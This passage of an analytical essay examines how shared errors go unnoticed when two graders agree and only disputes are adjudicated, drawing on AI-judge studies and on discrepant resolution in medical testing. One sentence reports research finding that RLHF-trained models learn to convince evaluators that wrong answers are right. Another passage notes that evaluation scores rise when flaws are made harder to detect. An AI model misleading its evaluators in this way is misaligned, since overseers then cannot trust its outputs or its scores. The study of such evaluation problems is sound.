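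The First Proof reports offer evidence of how AI proofs go wrong, but they can't show how often experts miss the same flaw, because they record only the flaws that referees caught. The conditions were also unusually favourable, since the referees were specialists in each problem's field and could ask each other only to clarify mathematical points before making their own judgments. However, most of the refereeing took place at a two-day meeting, with up to four solutions per problem, each up to 12 pages long. An initial reading can fail. According to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI had been confident in one of its proofs for the first batch of First Proof problems, but reviewers later judged it incorrect.

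Flaws can also go unnoticed in short texts. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) rechecked labels for whether a generated text is factually consistent with its source. One source describes a man born with "his twin Charles", but the generated text calls Charles his "twin father". The rest of the sentence repeats the source almost word for word, and the original label was "consistent".

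In a study by Nahum and colleagues, two of the researchers acted as experts and separately labelled 222 examples on which AI models had disagreed with the original labels. They agreed on 75.7% and then discussed the others. Of the labels that changed in discussion, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". The researchers interpret this as a sign that contradictions are hard to find and that annotators often miss them at first.

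That interpretation is plausible, though the person who can point to a specific contradiction may also have an advantage in discussion. The 69.3% figure suggests that missed flaws were more common than false alarms, but the experts discussed only disputed examples, so it doesn't measure how many flaws they both missed.

The same study had three crowd workers label each of 400 examples. Of the examples that all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and corrected labels. These workers had little training and agreed barely more often than they would have by chance, so experts should do much better. But the results show that unanimous acceptance can be weak evidence of consistency when graders read carelessly.

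### How training and screening leave harder flaws

The way developers train AI models may make experts more likely to miss the same flaws. In training with human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that earn higher ratings. Flaws that raters usually miss don't lower the ratings, so this training may not remove them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models trained this way became better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

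Screening can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose AI outputs contain 100 flaws, and a grader has a 10% chance of missing each of 50 easy ones and a 60% chance of missing each of 50 hard ones. Two graders working separately would both miss 18.5% of the flaws on average. Now suppose an automatic checker, with the same chances of missing each flaw, first removes every flaw it finds. It leaves 5 easy flaws and 30 hard ones on average, and the two graders would both miss about 31% of those.

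The checker still helps, because the expected number of flaws that both graders miss falls from 18.5 to about 11. But the graders are less reliable on the flaws that remain. A team that measured their accuracy on unscreened outputs, or on flaws it planted itself, could overestimate how well they will perform on the work of a stronger AI system. This drop in reliability depends on the same flaws being hard for both the checker and the graders to detect.

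Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that their results may have arisen because compilers and tests tend to catch mistakes that only one programmer makes but miss misconceptions that programmers share.

### How strongly AI judges share errors

Researchers have measured error correlation directly among AI judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs or carry out similar labelling tasks. They often convert the correlation into a number of effective votes. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*,

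effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges count as ten votes if *r* is zero and as one vote if *r* is 1. In the example where a tenth of the items are hard, the two human graders' errors had a correlation of 0.33, so the graders would count as 1.5 votes. The measure describes how much independent information the votes contain, but does not by itself predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

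In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes.

All nine model judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Each item had three possible answers, so the judges did not always choose the same wrong one. They all gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, and adjudicating only disagreements would miss these errors.

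Kohli also tested whether item difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human annotators, could explain the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The models therefore have something else in common, or some items are hard for them for reasons that human disagreement does not reflect.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five openly available models two kinds of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and together the ten were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

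Stronger models made fewer errors but had a larger share of those errors in common. On 400 pairs of responses, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their average error correlation was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each have an error rate of 8% and that correlation, one is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the other is wrong. Comparing their verdicts would reveal only about 40% of each judge's errors.

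Combining strong and weak models made the errors more varied. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was only 0.07, and a panel of six leading and five open models was worth 3.8 votes, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. However, a majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. Varied errors help expose mistakes by making graders disagree, but they don't make up for weaker judgment when the panel decides by majority vote.

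All these correlations are between AI models, so they can't be used as estimates of the error correlation between two mathematicians or two doctors. Kohli does give a human comparison, in which ten annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This corresponds to an error correlation of between 0.08 and 0.16. But the annotators were crowd workers, and Kohli simulated each panel by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 available for each item. Random draws capture the correlation that arises because some items are harder than others, but they leave out any extra overlap between particular people, such as two specialists who trained together or discussed an answer.

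## How does checking only disagreements distort reported accuracy?

Medical researchers argued about the same shortcut in the 1990s. To evaluate a new laboratory test, they often ran it alongside an older, imperfect test on every specimen and used a third test only when the first two disagreed. This method, called discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis, accepts matching test results unchecked, just as disagreement-triggered adjudication accepts matching grades. Statisticians worked out which accuracy figures it distorts and in which direction.

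Sensitivity and specificity are two measures of a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative.

### Why researchers retested only the disputes

Much of the argument concerned *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium. In the established test, labs tried to grow the bacterium in cell culture. Newer tests copied its DNA until there was enough to detect, and they could find infections that culture missed. A study that treated culture as the truth would count each of these infections as a false positive.

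In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 are infected. Culture detects 70 of the infections and the new test detects 90, and neither test gives false positives. If the tests miss infections independently, both detect 63, only the new test detects 27, only culture detects 7, and neither detects 3. When the new test is judged against culture, the 27 infections that only it detects are counted as false positives. Its apparent specificity is therefore 903 out of 930, or 97.1%, although its true specificity is 100%.

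Suppose the researchers retest those 27 people with a perfect third test. All 27 are infected, so the researchers reclassify them and the apparent specificity rises to the correct 100%. The apparent sensitivity, however, becomes less accurate. Against culture alone it was 63 out of 70, or 90%, which is the true figure. After the retest it is 90 out of 97, or 92.8%, because the 3 infected people whom both tests missed still count as healthy.

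### The case against discrepant resolution

In *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (*The Lancet*, 1996), Hadgu argued that discrepant analysis biases estimates of sensitivity and specificity upwards, even if a perfect test resolves the disputes. Hadgu concluded that researchers should not use it to evaluate diagnostic tests.

Simple counting shows why a perfect third test does not help. Let *a* be the number of people with the condition whom the new test detects, *b* the number whom only the older test detects, and *m* the number whom both tests miss. Let *c* be the number of healthy people whom both tests wrongly call positive. If a perfect test settles every dispute, then

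true sensitivity = a / (a + b + m)

apparent sensitivity = (a + c) / (a + b + c)

The people in *m* drop out of the denominator, which raises the apparent sensitivity. The people in *c* count as successful detections, which raises it further. The third test can't correct either number, because the first two tests agreed on all of them. The apparent sensitivity is therefore always at least as high as the true figure. The same reasoning applies to specificity.

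The third test is usually imperfect too. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated the bias for tests of varying quality and found that it usually inflates the results. Its size and direction depend on the sensitivity and specificity of all three tests. The share of abnormal specimens also matters, especially for estimates of sensitivity when that share is low. The formula suggests this is partly because *a* is small when few people have the condition, so even a few shared false positives can make up a large part of the apparent cases.

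### The case for it

Defenders of discrepant analysis compared it with the alternative of treating culture results as the truth. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, made this comparison under conditions typical of chlamydia testing and concluded that discrepant analysis gives only a small bias in specificity, generally smaller than the bias from using culture alone.

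They were more cautious about sensitivity, which they found depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly lower. If culture's specificity is 99% in the invented group of 1,000, it wrongly calls 9 of the 900 healthy people positive. In the version of the method that Green and colleagues studied, researchers retest only people who are positive on the new test and negative on culture. If the new test is negative for all 9, they are therefore never retested and remain in the data as infections that the new test missed. This one-point drop in culture's specificity lowers the new test's apparent sensitivity from 92.8% to 84.9% (90 out of 106), when its true sensitivity is 90%.

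In that second case, however, culture alone would have done worse, giving 63 out of 79, or 79.7%. More generally, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) point out in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that resolving the disputes always gives higher figures than leaving them unresolved, but either set can be more accurate, depending on how the older test's errors are distributed.

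In *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) returned to the question with exact formulas for several methods. They review the heavy criticism of discrepant analysis but report that it "surprisingly arises as the preferable method in some scenarios".

Suppose 10% of people have a condition, the new test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the other two tests each have 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and all errors are independent. Their formulas then give an apparent sensitivity of only 55.7% when the new test is compared with one of the others. Discrepant analysis gives 93.8%, which is too high but much closer to the true 90%. It also gives a specificity of 89.5%, slightly below the true 90%, so an imperfect third test can reverse the usual direction of the bias.

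The result of discrepant analysis also depends on whether the two tests err independently. If the older test misses every case that the new test misses, the result rises from 93.8% to 97.7%, although the new test is no better.

Experts typically advise against discrepancy analysis because of its bias, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of methods for evaluating tests without a perfect standard (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019). Some modified versions also retest a sample of people on whom the first two tests agreed. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call for more research on whether these versions remove enough of the bias.

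### The FDA's worked example

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) calls discrepant resolution "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison test.

It illustrates the problem with an example in which 220 people take a new test and a comparison test. The last two columns of this table show their true condition according to a reference standard. Researchers using discrepant resolution would not have that information for the first and last rows.

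| New test | Comparison test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests agree on 211 people (40 + 171) and disagree on 9. Both tests are wrong on 7 of the 211, missing the condition in 6 people and wrongly finding it in 1. The hidden error rate is therefore 7 out of 211, or 3.3%.

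Researchers check the 9 disputed results against the reference standard and find that the new test was right on 8 and the comparison test on 1. They correct the 8 wrong comparison results and leave the 211 matching results unchanged. The new test now agrees with the revised results on 219 of the 220 people.

| Figure for the new test | Before resolution | After resolution | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
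| Sensitivity | 40/44 = 90.9% | 45/46 = 97.8% | 44/51 = 86.3% |
| Specificity | 171/176 = 97.2% | 174/174 = 100% | 168/169 = 99.4% |
| Overall agreement or accuracy | 211/220 = 95.9% | 219/220 = 99.5% | 212/220 = 96.4% |

The new test misses 7 of the 51 people who have the condition, but the revised results show only 1 miss. The comparison test also missed the other 6, so they are counted as healthy. The new test's sensitivity was 4.6 percentage points too high before the disagreements were resolved and 11.5 points too high afterward.

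The specificity estimate does improve, from 2.2 points too low to 0.6 points too high, which fits Green and colleagues' defence. In the last row, the unresolved agreement of 95.9% is closer to the new test's true accuracy than the resolved figure is. When a perfect test settles the disagreements, the apparent accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by exactly the proportion of shared errors, 7 out of 220.

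### Why even a coin flip raises agreement

Researchers run a third test only where the new test and the comparison test disagree. If the third result matches the new test, they change the comparison result, and the disagreement becomes an agreement. If it matches the comparison test, the disagreement stays. Because researchers do not retest anyone on whom the first two tests agree, no agreement can become a disagreement, and so measured agreement can only rise or stay the same.

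This is true however bad the third test is, and the FDA points out that a coin flip, which contains no information about anyone's health, would also raise agreement. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each of the 9 disputes in the example with 220 people, and it favours the new test in 5 of them, 3 of the first kind in the table and 2 of the second. Agreement rises from 95.9% to 216 out of 220, or 98.2%, and apparent sensitivity rises from 90.9% to 43 out of 45, or 95.6%. Agreement would stay at 95.9% only if all 9 flips went against the new test, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

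A rise in agreement after adjudication is therefore no evidence that the adjudicator was right. The FDA advises researchers to report the original results and the retest results separately, without combining them into a revised table. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a reference standard. It says researchers can get unbiased estimates only if they use a reference standard as the third test and apply it to at least some of the people on whom the first two tests agreed.

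### From laboratory tests to graders

The two graders correspond to the two tests, and the adjudicator corresponds to the third. In both settings, errors that the first two share remain in the final classification.

But in discrepant resolution, the new test being evaluated also helps decide who counts as having the condition. If it makes the same mistake as the comparison test, that mistake becomes part of the standard and counts as a correct result for the new test. Human graders instead produce labels for evaluating an AI system, which usually has no part in setting them. The graders' shared errors can raise or lower the system's score, depending on which kind of mistake they share.

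Let *f* be the share of a system's outputs that are flawed, *M* the share of flawed outputs that both graders accept, and *S* the share of correct outputs that both reject. If the adjudicator decides every dispute correctly,

reported accuracy − true accuracy = f × M − (1 − f) × S

The first term is the credit the system gets for flawed outputs that both graders accept, and the second is the credit it loses for correct outputs that both reject. If graders miss flaws more often than they invent them, the score will usually be too high. But it can be too low for a very accurate system, which has few flawed outputs for graders to accept and many correct ones for them to reject. If only 2% of outputs are flawed, *M* is 16% and *S* is 1%, shared false acceptances add 0.32 percentage points and shared false rejections subtract 0.98. A system with a true accuracy of 98% then scores about 97.3%.

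The medical analogy is much closer when a team uses adjudicated labels to measure the accuracy of the graders who helped produce them, including when one of those graders is an AI judge. Errors that both graders made then count as correct grades, so each grader's measured accuracy is too high if the disputes are decided correctly.

The same distortion occurs when a team reviews its reference answers only where an AI system disagrees with them. In the myeloma study by Moll and colleagues, such a review found 11 wrong reference answers, and correcting them would add about 2.3 percentage points to the system's score. The review could not lower the score, because it would leave out questions on which the system and the reference made the same mistake.

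### Two systems that deserve the same score

Shared errors can affect comparisons between AI systems even if the same careful graders assess every system. In a hypothetical evaluation, systems A and B each produce 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are flawed, so both have a true accuracy of 80%. A's flaws are obvious, and each grader misses 5% of them. B's flaws are subtle, in the way that can lead experts to miss the same gap in a proof, and each grader misses 40% of them. Within each system's outputs, the graders miss flaws independently, and they never reject a correct output. The adjudicator decides every dispute correctly.

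| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Flaws that one grader misses, on average | 10 | 80 |
| Disputed outputs, on average | 19 | 96 |
| Flaws that both graders miss, on average | 0.5 | 32 |
| Expected score with one grader | 81% | 88% |
| Expected score after adjudication | 80.05% | 83.2% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Both graders miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of A's flaws and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of B's. Adding the second grader and the adjudicator reduces B's unearned advantage from 7 points to about 3. The remaining advantage comes entirely from flaws that neither grader noticed.

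The graders would agree on 90.4% of B's outputs, which happens to be the agreement rate that Dekoninck and colleagues found for the Open Proof Corpus. Few readers would find that figure worrying. The graders would also seem to catch a larger share of flawed outputs than they do. Each catches 120 of the 168 outputs whose final label is "flawed", or 71.4%, but 200 outputs are actually flawed, so the true rate is 60%.

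The example assumes that the graders' misses are independent within each system. If their misses instead have a correlation of 0.5 among each system's flawed outputs, both graders miss 28% of B's flaws and about 2.6% of A's. B then scores 85.6% and A about 80.5%.

A larger evaluation would make the false difference look more certain. With 1,000 outputs per system, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.5 percentage points for A's score and ±2.3 for B's, so a careful reader might not conclude that B is better. With 10,000 outputs, both margins shrink to less than 1 point and B's lead looks real. As the FDA says of diagnostic studies, adding subjects does not reduce bias.

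The ranking of the systems can also be wrong. If B's true accuracy were 77%, its expected score would be 77% + 0.16 × 23%, or about 80.7%, which is still above A's. The two scores would be equal if B's true accuracy were about 76%.

A and B could also be successive versions of one system. If a developer made every flaw harder to notice without fixing any, the score would rise by about 3 points. Comparisons over time are especially prone to this distortion if newer systems make fewer obvious mistakes, because the graders then miss a larger share of the errors.

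### When rankings survive

Shared errors do less harm to a comparison when the systems' flaws are equally hard to notice. If graders jointly miss the same share *M* of each system's flaws and never reject correct outputs, then

reported difference = true difference × (1 − M)

With an *M* of 16%, systems with true accuracies of 80% and 85% score 83.2% and 87.4%. Both scores are too high, and the difference shrinks from 5 points to 4.2, but the better system still ranks higher.

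Simulations of medical tests show a similar pattern. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports that an imperfect reference test can have a fairly limited effect on the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between two new tests. Strong bias arose only when one new test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference test's errors and the other's were not. In the grading example, this would mean that both graders miss B's flaws much more often than A's.

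The bias can also reverse the ranking of two tests in screening trials. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* considers a hypothetical trial in which everyone takes two screening tests. Biopsy establishes the disease status of some participants, while the others get only less sensitive follow-up. In one example, the true sensitivities are 0.34 for the first test and 0.43 for the second, but the observed sensitivities would be 0.76 and 0.51, so researchers would choose the worse test. Because the numbers are hypothetical, the example shows that a reversal is possible but not how often it happens.

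### How a wrong answer key differs

Many evaluations compare a system's answers with a key that experts wrote beforehand. An error in the key usually affects scores differently from a flaw that two graders both overlook. If the key is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses the point, and a system that answers incorrectly gains it only by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

Suppose the answer key for a 1,000-question test has 50 wrong answers. A perfect system scores 95%. A system that answers 60% of the questions correctly, both overall and among those 50, scores 57% if it never gives the key's wrong answers. The faulty key lowers the better system's score by 5 points and the weaker one's by 3, which narrows the difference between them. In the grading example, by contrast, shared false acceptances raised scores and created a difference where none existed.

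Diagnostic tests can also appear less accurate than they are. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical case from 1990 in which errors in the comparison test make a new test's sensitivity appear to be 67.1% when it is actually 98%. Subtil and colleagues prove that comparison with a single imperfect test can't overstate a useful new test's sensitivity or specificity if the two tests' errors are independent. Sufficiently correlated errors can cause the comparison to overstate them. A faulty answer key can likewise inflate a system's score if the system tends to make the same mistakes as the experts who wrote the key.

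Errors that two experts share can therefore lower a score when the experts write the reference answers, as in the myeloma study. The likely direction of the distortion depends first on whether the experts judged the system's outputs or wrote the answers it had to match.

### When checking only disputes is good enough

Adjudicating only disagreements works well for improving a set of labels at low cost. For system B, one grader alone would leave 80 wrong labels on average, and adding a second grader and a perfect adjudicator would reduce that to 32. The adjudicator would correct 48 of the first grader's mistakes by reading 96 disputed outputs, whereas a random selection of 96 outputs would contain only about 8 of that grader's mistakes. This may be enough when labels need only be mostly right, such as training data for a model that can tolerate some noise.

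An imperfect adjudicator can still improve the labels. If two graders have the same error rate and only two grades are possible, each is right on about half of the disputed items. An adjudicator who is right on more than half of them will therefore leave fewer wrong labels than one grader alone. Settling the disputes by coin flip would raise the first grader's agreement with the final labels, but on average it would leave B with the same 80 wrong labels.

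Checking the disputes can also show which of two graders is more accurate. In the FDA's example, the new test was right in 8 disputes and the comparison test in 1, so the new test made 7 fewer errors. That difference holds for total errors too, because the 7 errors the tests share count equally against both. But if only the disputes are counted, the comparison test appears to make eight times as many errors as the new test, when it actually makes about twice as many (15 versus 8). The FDA therefore accepts that applying a reference standard to the disputes can show which test is right more often, but not how large its relative advantage is.

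Reported scores can also be reliable if a team has shown that shared errors are rare, for instance by regrading a random sample of the items the graders agreed on. How rare they must be depends on the claim. If both graders are wrong on at most 0.5% of each system's outputs and the disputes are decided correctly, shared errors can change the difference between two systems' scores by at most 1 percentage point. A 5-point lead would still be at least 4 points without those errors, but a 1-point lead could be entirely due to them.

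The team needs this evidence for each system separately. If it combined the outputs of A and B, the hidden error rate would be about 1.7%, which seems too low to explain a 3-point difference between their scores, but the separate rates are about 0.05% for A and 3.5% for B.

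## What has been found when agreed items were checked?

Measuring a hidden error rate requires regrading items on which two graders agreed. Few teams do this, because it takes expert time on items that look settled. Three studies from 2026 checked samples of agreed items and estimated error rates from under 1% to more than half, depending on the study and the label. In all three, at least one of the two agreeing sources was automatic. There is very little direct evidence on pairs of experts grading AI outputs. The closest evidence on human experts comes from eye screening and lawyers' document review.

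### A label generator and a panel of AI judges

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 12,726 synthetic product listings built at Amazon. Each item pairs a product description with a claim such as "colour: silver", and its label says whether the description supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unknown. The system that generated the listings also labelled each one, and 21 AI judges (seven models, each with three prompts) then voted on what the label should be.

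The judges' majority matched the generator's label on 11,310 items (88.9%), and the team accepted those labels without human review. An expert decided the other 1,416. The expert therefore adjudicated only disagreements, with the generator and the judges in place of two graders.

To test the shortcut, an expert checked 400 of the accepted items, 100 in each of four languages. All 21 judges had agreed on 100 of them and had split on the other 300. The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels and 12 of the 300 others. The expert was also unsure about six labels, which the team left standing. Unanimous items were a quarter of the sample but 40.8% of all accepted items, so Scarinci and colleagues weighted the two results accordingly:

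hidden error rate = (0.408 × 0%) + (0.592 × 4.0%) = 2.37%

That is about 268 wrong labels among the 11,310. Checking the disputed items had revealed 946 of the generator's mistakes, so roughly a fifth of all its mistakes were on items where the panel agreed with it.

The generator's accuracy appeared to be 92.6% when the team counted every accepted label as right, but including the hidden errors lowers it to 90.5%. The released labels, which include the expert's decisions on the disputes, have an estimated accuracy of 97.9%. If the expert decided every dispute correctly, treating every agreed label as correct would have put this figure at 100%. Scarinci and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from differences of less than about two points between systems tested on this dataset.

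The reported 95% confidence interval for the released labels is 96.7% to 99.0%, but the calculation assumes that unanimous items have no errors. Finding no errors in a check of *n* items is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*, or 3% for 100 items. If 3% of the unanimous labels were wrong, the hidden error rate would be about 3.6%.

The expert could see the panel's label while checking it, which might make a reviewer more likely to accept it. A second annotator relabelled the same 400 items without seeing the panel's votes or the expert's decisions, and disagreed with the panel on 5, none of which had a unanimous panel vote. With the same weighting, that gives a hidden error rate of about 1.0%. However, the published counts are inconsistent. If the expert overturned 12 labels and the second annotator overturned 5, they must have differed on at least 7 items, but the reported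 number is 5. Neither check came from outside the project, since both people were researchers on it.

### Two runs of the same model

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited a benchmark of 1,507 computer-security tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to write an input that triggers a known flaw in a program. They checked whether each task's description, software patch and supplied program versions all matched that flaw, so the labels describe the tasks, not an agent's work.

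One AI model labelled every task in two separate runs with the same instructions, and the labels matched on 1,400 tasks. Two experts re-audited each of the other 107, and a third decided when they differed. Ding and Wu point out that both runs could make the same mistake, so they also had two reviewers independently assess a sample of 90 of the 1,400 tasks without seeing the model's labels.

This check changed two labels. In both cases, the model had reported that the supposedly repaired program still contained a flaw matching the task's description. For one task, the patch was incomplete, but the repaired version already included a later fix that the model had not accounted for. For the other, the remaining flaw was in a part of the program that the description did not cover.

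The reviewers sampled 25 of the 149 tasks with that label and found two errors, which suggests that about 12 of the 149 labels are wrong. They found no errors under any other label, so the weighted estimate is 12 out of 1,400, or 0.85%.

Ding and Wu decline to call 0.85% an upper bound. The true rate could be higher, because the reviewers checked only 40 of the 1,134 tasks in which the model had found nothing wrong. They found no errors in those 40, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7.5%, or 85 of the 1,134 tasks. Those errors would be faulty tasks that the model passed as sound, the equivalent of false acceptances. The check was much better at finding false alarms, because Ding and Wu sampled more heavily from the tasks that the model had marked as faulty.

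### A classroom program and a transcript

Jain, Fütterer and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Role-Aware Segmentation of Classroom Recordings*, developed a program that identifies when a teacher is speaking and when a student is. They compared its labels with those taken from human transcripts. A trained annotator then listened to about 5,000 clips from 202 recordings without knowing either label. In total, 1,119 of the clips came from stretches where the two labels agreed.

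Where both sources labeled the speaker "teacher", they were wrong for 3.5% of the audited time, compared with 56.5% where both chose "student". During the supposed student time, the teacher was speaking for 18%, nobody was speaking for another 38%, and a student was speaking for the remaining 44%. If we leave out the time without speech, the teacher was speaking for 18 / (18 + 44), or about 29%, of the rest, which is a more useful measure of how often the two sources confuse a teacher with a student.

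The recordings contain about 46 hours of agreed teacher time and 13 hours of agreed student time. The hidden error rate for the two combined is about 15%, which is far higher than the rate for the teacher label alone and far lower than the rate for the student label alone.

The program and the transcripts both use "student" partly as a default. The program gives that label to any voice it does not classify as the teacher's. The transcripts record when each turn starts but not when it ends, so a student's turn is treated as lasting until the next recorded turn and can include pauses or brief remarks by the teacher. Jain and colleagues also trained the program on labels derived from the transcripts, so it may have learned some of their mistakes. The exact percentages depend on what one annotator heard, although a smaller pilot check by one of the researchers found results in the same direction.

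### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Sources that agreed | Agreed items checked | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Wu | Two runs of one AI model | 90 of 1,400 tasks | 0.85% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Label generator and majority of 21 AI judges | 400 of 11,310 items | 2.37% (about 1.0% with the second annotator) |
| Jain and colleagues, teacher speech | Program and human transcript | 559 clips | 3.5% of the time |
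| Jain and colleagues, student speech | Program and human transcript | 560 clips | 56.5% of the time |

Chance could account for the differences among the three lowest rates. The 0.85% estimate is based on two errors and the 2.37% estimate on twelve, so we can't conclude that errors are rarer when two runs of one model agree than when a generator and a panel agree. The choice of checker also matters when errors are this rare, as the two annotators for SynthAVE show.

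The 95% confidence interval for student speech runs from 51% to 62%, so chance can't explain the result. A default label is a more likely cause, because two sources that both use the same label by default when they detect nothing else will often agree by mistake. The pattern is milder in SynthAVE, where the expert overturned 5.0% of the panel's "unknown" labels, 2.2% of its "correct" labels and none of its 58 "incorrect" labels. Experts who grade proofs may also use "correct" as a default when they look for a flaw and don't find one.

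Agreement is also stronger evidence that a label is correct when it is harder to reach. The 21 judges in SynthAVE came from seven model families, and the check found no errors among the items where all of them agreed with the generator. A second run of the same model is a much weaker test, since it may repeat the first run's mistakes. Even so, few of the agreed labels will be wrong if the model is accurate.

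### Evidence from human experts

None of these rates applies to pairs of human experts. Cecil and Freedman's study of medical chatbot answers is closer in subject, but it did not sample the agreed text at random, so it can't show how often people are wrong when they agree that an answer is sound.

Studies of eye screening give better estimates of how often experts miss the same thing. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied retinal photographs from patients screened for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye's blood vessels. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed each one they had graded differently until they agreed.

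The discussions changed the majority grade on 113 photographs (6.2%), and 97 of those changes were to a more severe grade. The original majority grade had missed 25 (11.9%) of the 210 cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse. At least two of the three specialists had therefore graded each of those 25 cases too low, and the cases were discussed only because the three grades were not identical. The specialists did not discuss photographs on which all three had agreed, so the study can't show how often unanimous grades were wrong.

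Three ophthalmologists (eye doctors) without the specialists' further training in retinal disease graded the same photographs. Krause and colleagues compared the ophthalmologists' majority grade with the specialists' consensus on every photograph, including those on which all three ophthalmologists agreed, so this comparison is closer to an audit of agreed grades. The ophthalmologists' majority missed 34 of the 210 cases, or 16.2%.

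If we take the specialists' consensus as the truth, we can use these figures to set limits on how often two ophthalmologists missed the same case. At least two of the three must have graded each of the 34 cases too low. If exactly two did so each time, each of the three possible pairs missed about 11 cases on average. If all three did, every pair missed all 34. So on average, two ophthalmologists both missed between 5% and 16% of the moderate or worse cases. Independent errors would have produced about 6%, which is within that range, so we can't tell from these figures whether the ophthalmologists' errors were correlated.

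If a clinic had two of these ophthalmologists decide only whether the disease was at least moderate, and called in a specialist when they disagreed, the specialist would never see the 11 to 34 cases that both had missed. They make up as much as 16% of all cases of at least moderate disease, but less than 2% of all the photographs, because more than four-fifths of the photographs showed no disease. When Krause and colleagues looked at why the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus, the most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel.

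In breast screening, later diagnoses reveal some of the cancers that two readers both missed, a check that most grading lacks. Where programmes use double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further reader or a group discussion commonly settles the cases on which they differ. If both radiologists see nothing suspicious, the programme usually takes no further action, and a cancer they both missed is found only when a doctor diagnoses it later. Counting later diagnoses does not directly show how often both radiologists miss a cancer, because some of those cancers were not yet visible on the original mammogram.

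People can easily mistake an unchallenged judgment for an agreed one. In 2009 the Legal Track of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology, had teams search the emails of the energy company Enron for documents relevant to a mock lawsuit. Law students, lawyers and professional reviewers judged a sample of 49,285 documents (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*). The teams could then appeal any judgment to the senior lawyer who had defined what counted as relevant, and judgments that nobody appealed became final.

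Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, report that the teams appealed 2,976 judgments and that 89% of the appeals succeeded. They assumed that the teams mostly agreed with the judgments they did not appeal, and concluded that the original judgments were about 95% accurate. They acknowledge that they did not examine any documents on which the reviewers and the teams had agreed.

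The appeal records are reason to doubt the assumption. According to Hedin and colleagues, 5 of the 24 sets of search results led to no appeals, although each of the five conflicted with the reviewers' judgments on hundreds or thousands of documents. For a request about the company's contacts with financial analysts, one team's results conflicted with the reviewers' judgments on 1,067 documents. The team appealed 49 of these and won 48. Another team appealed none of its 2,517 conflicts. The organisers considered the scores for this request unreliable because many errors had probably gone uncorrected.

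Most of the errors that came to light were clear mistakes. Grossman and Cormack re-examined a sample of the overturned judgments and found the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% of them. One reviewer had marked an email as irrelevant to a request about the destruction of documents, although its writer mentioned shredding until 11am. The senior lawyers also made mistakes. When one took a fresh look at ten of her own decisions that Cormack had questioned, she reversed three and called two arguable.

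Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010), in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, proposed that an authority check a sample of the judgments, so that the estimated error rate would not depend on which ones the teams appealed. In 2010 the track's organisers instead gave 10% of each topic's documents to more than one reviewer and used the reviewers' agreement to estimate and correct errors, as Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2010) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track*. Second reviews can expose mistakes that no team appealed, but not those that both reviewers make.

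## What have later reviews of expert-checked benchmarks found?

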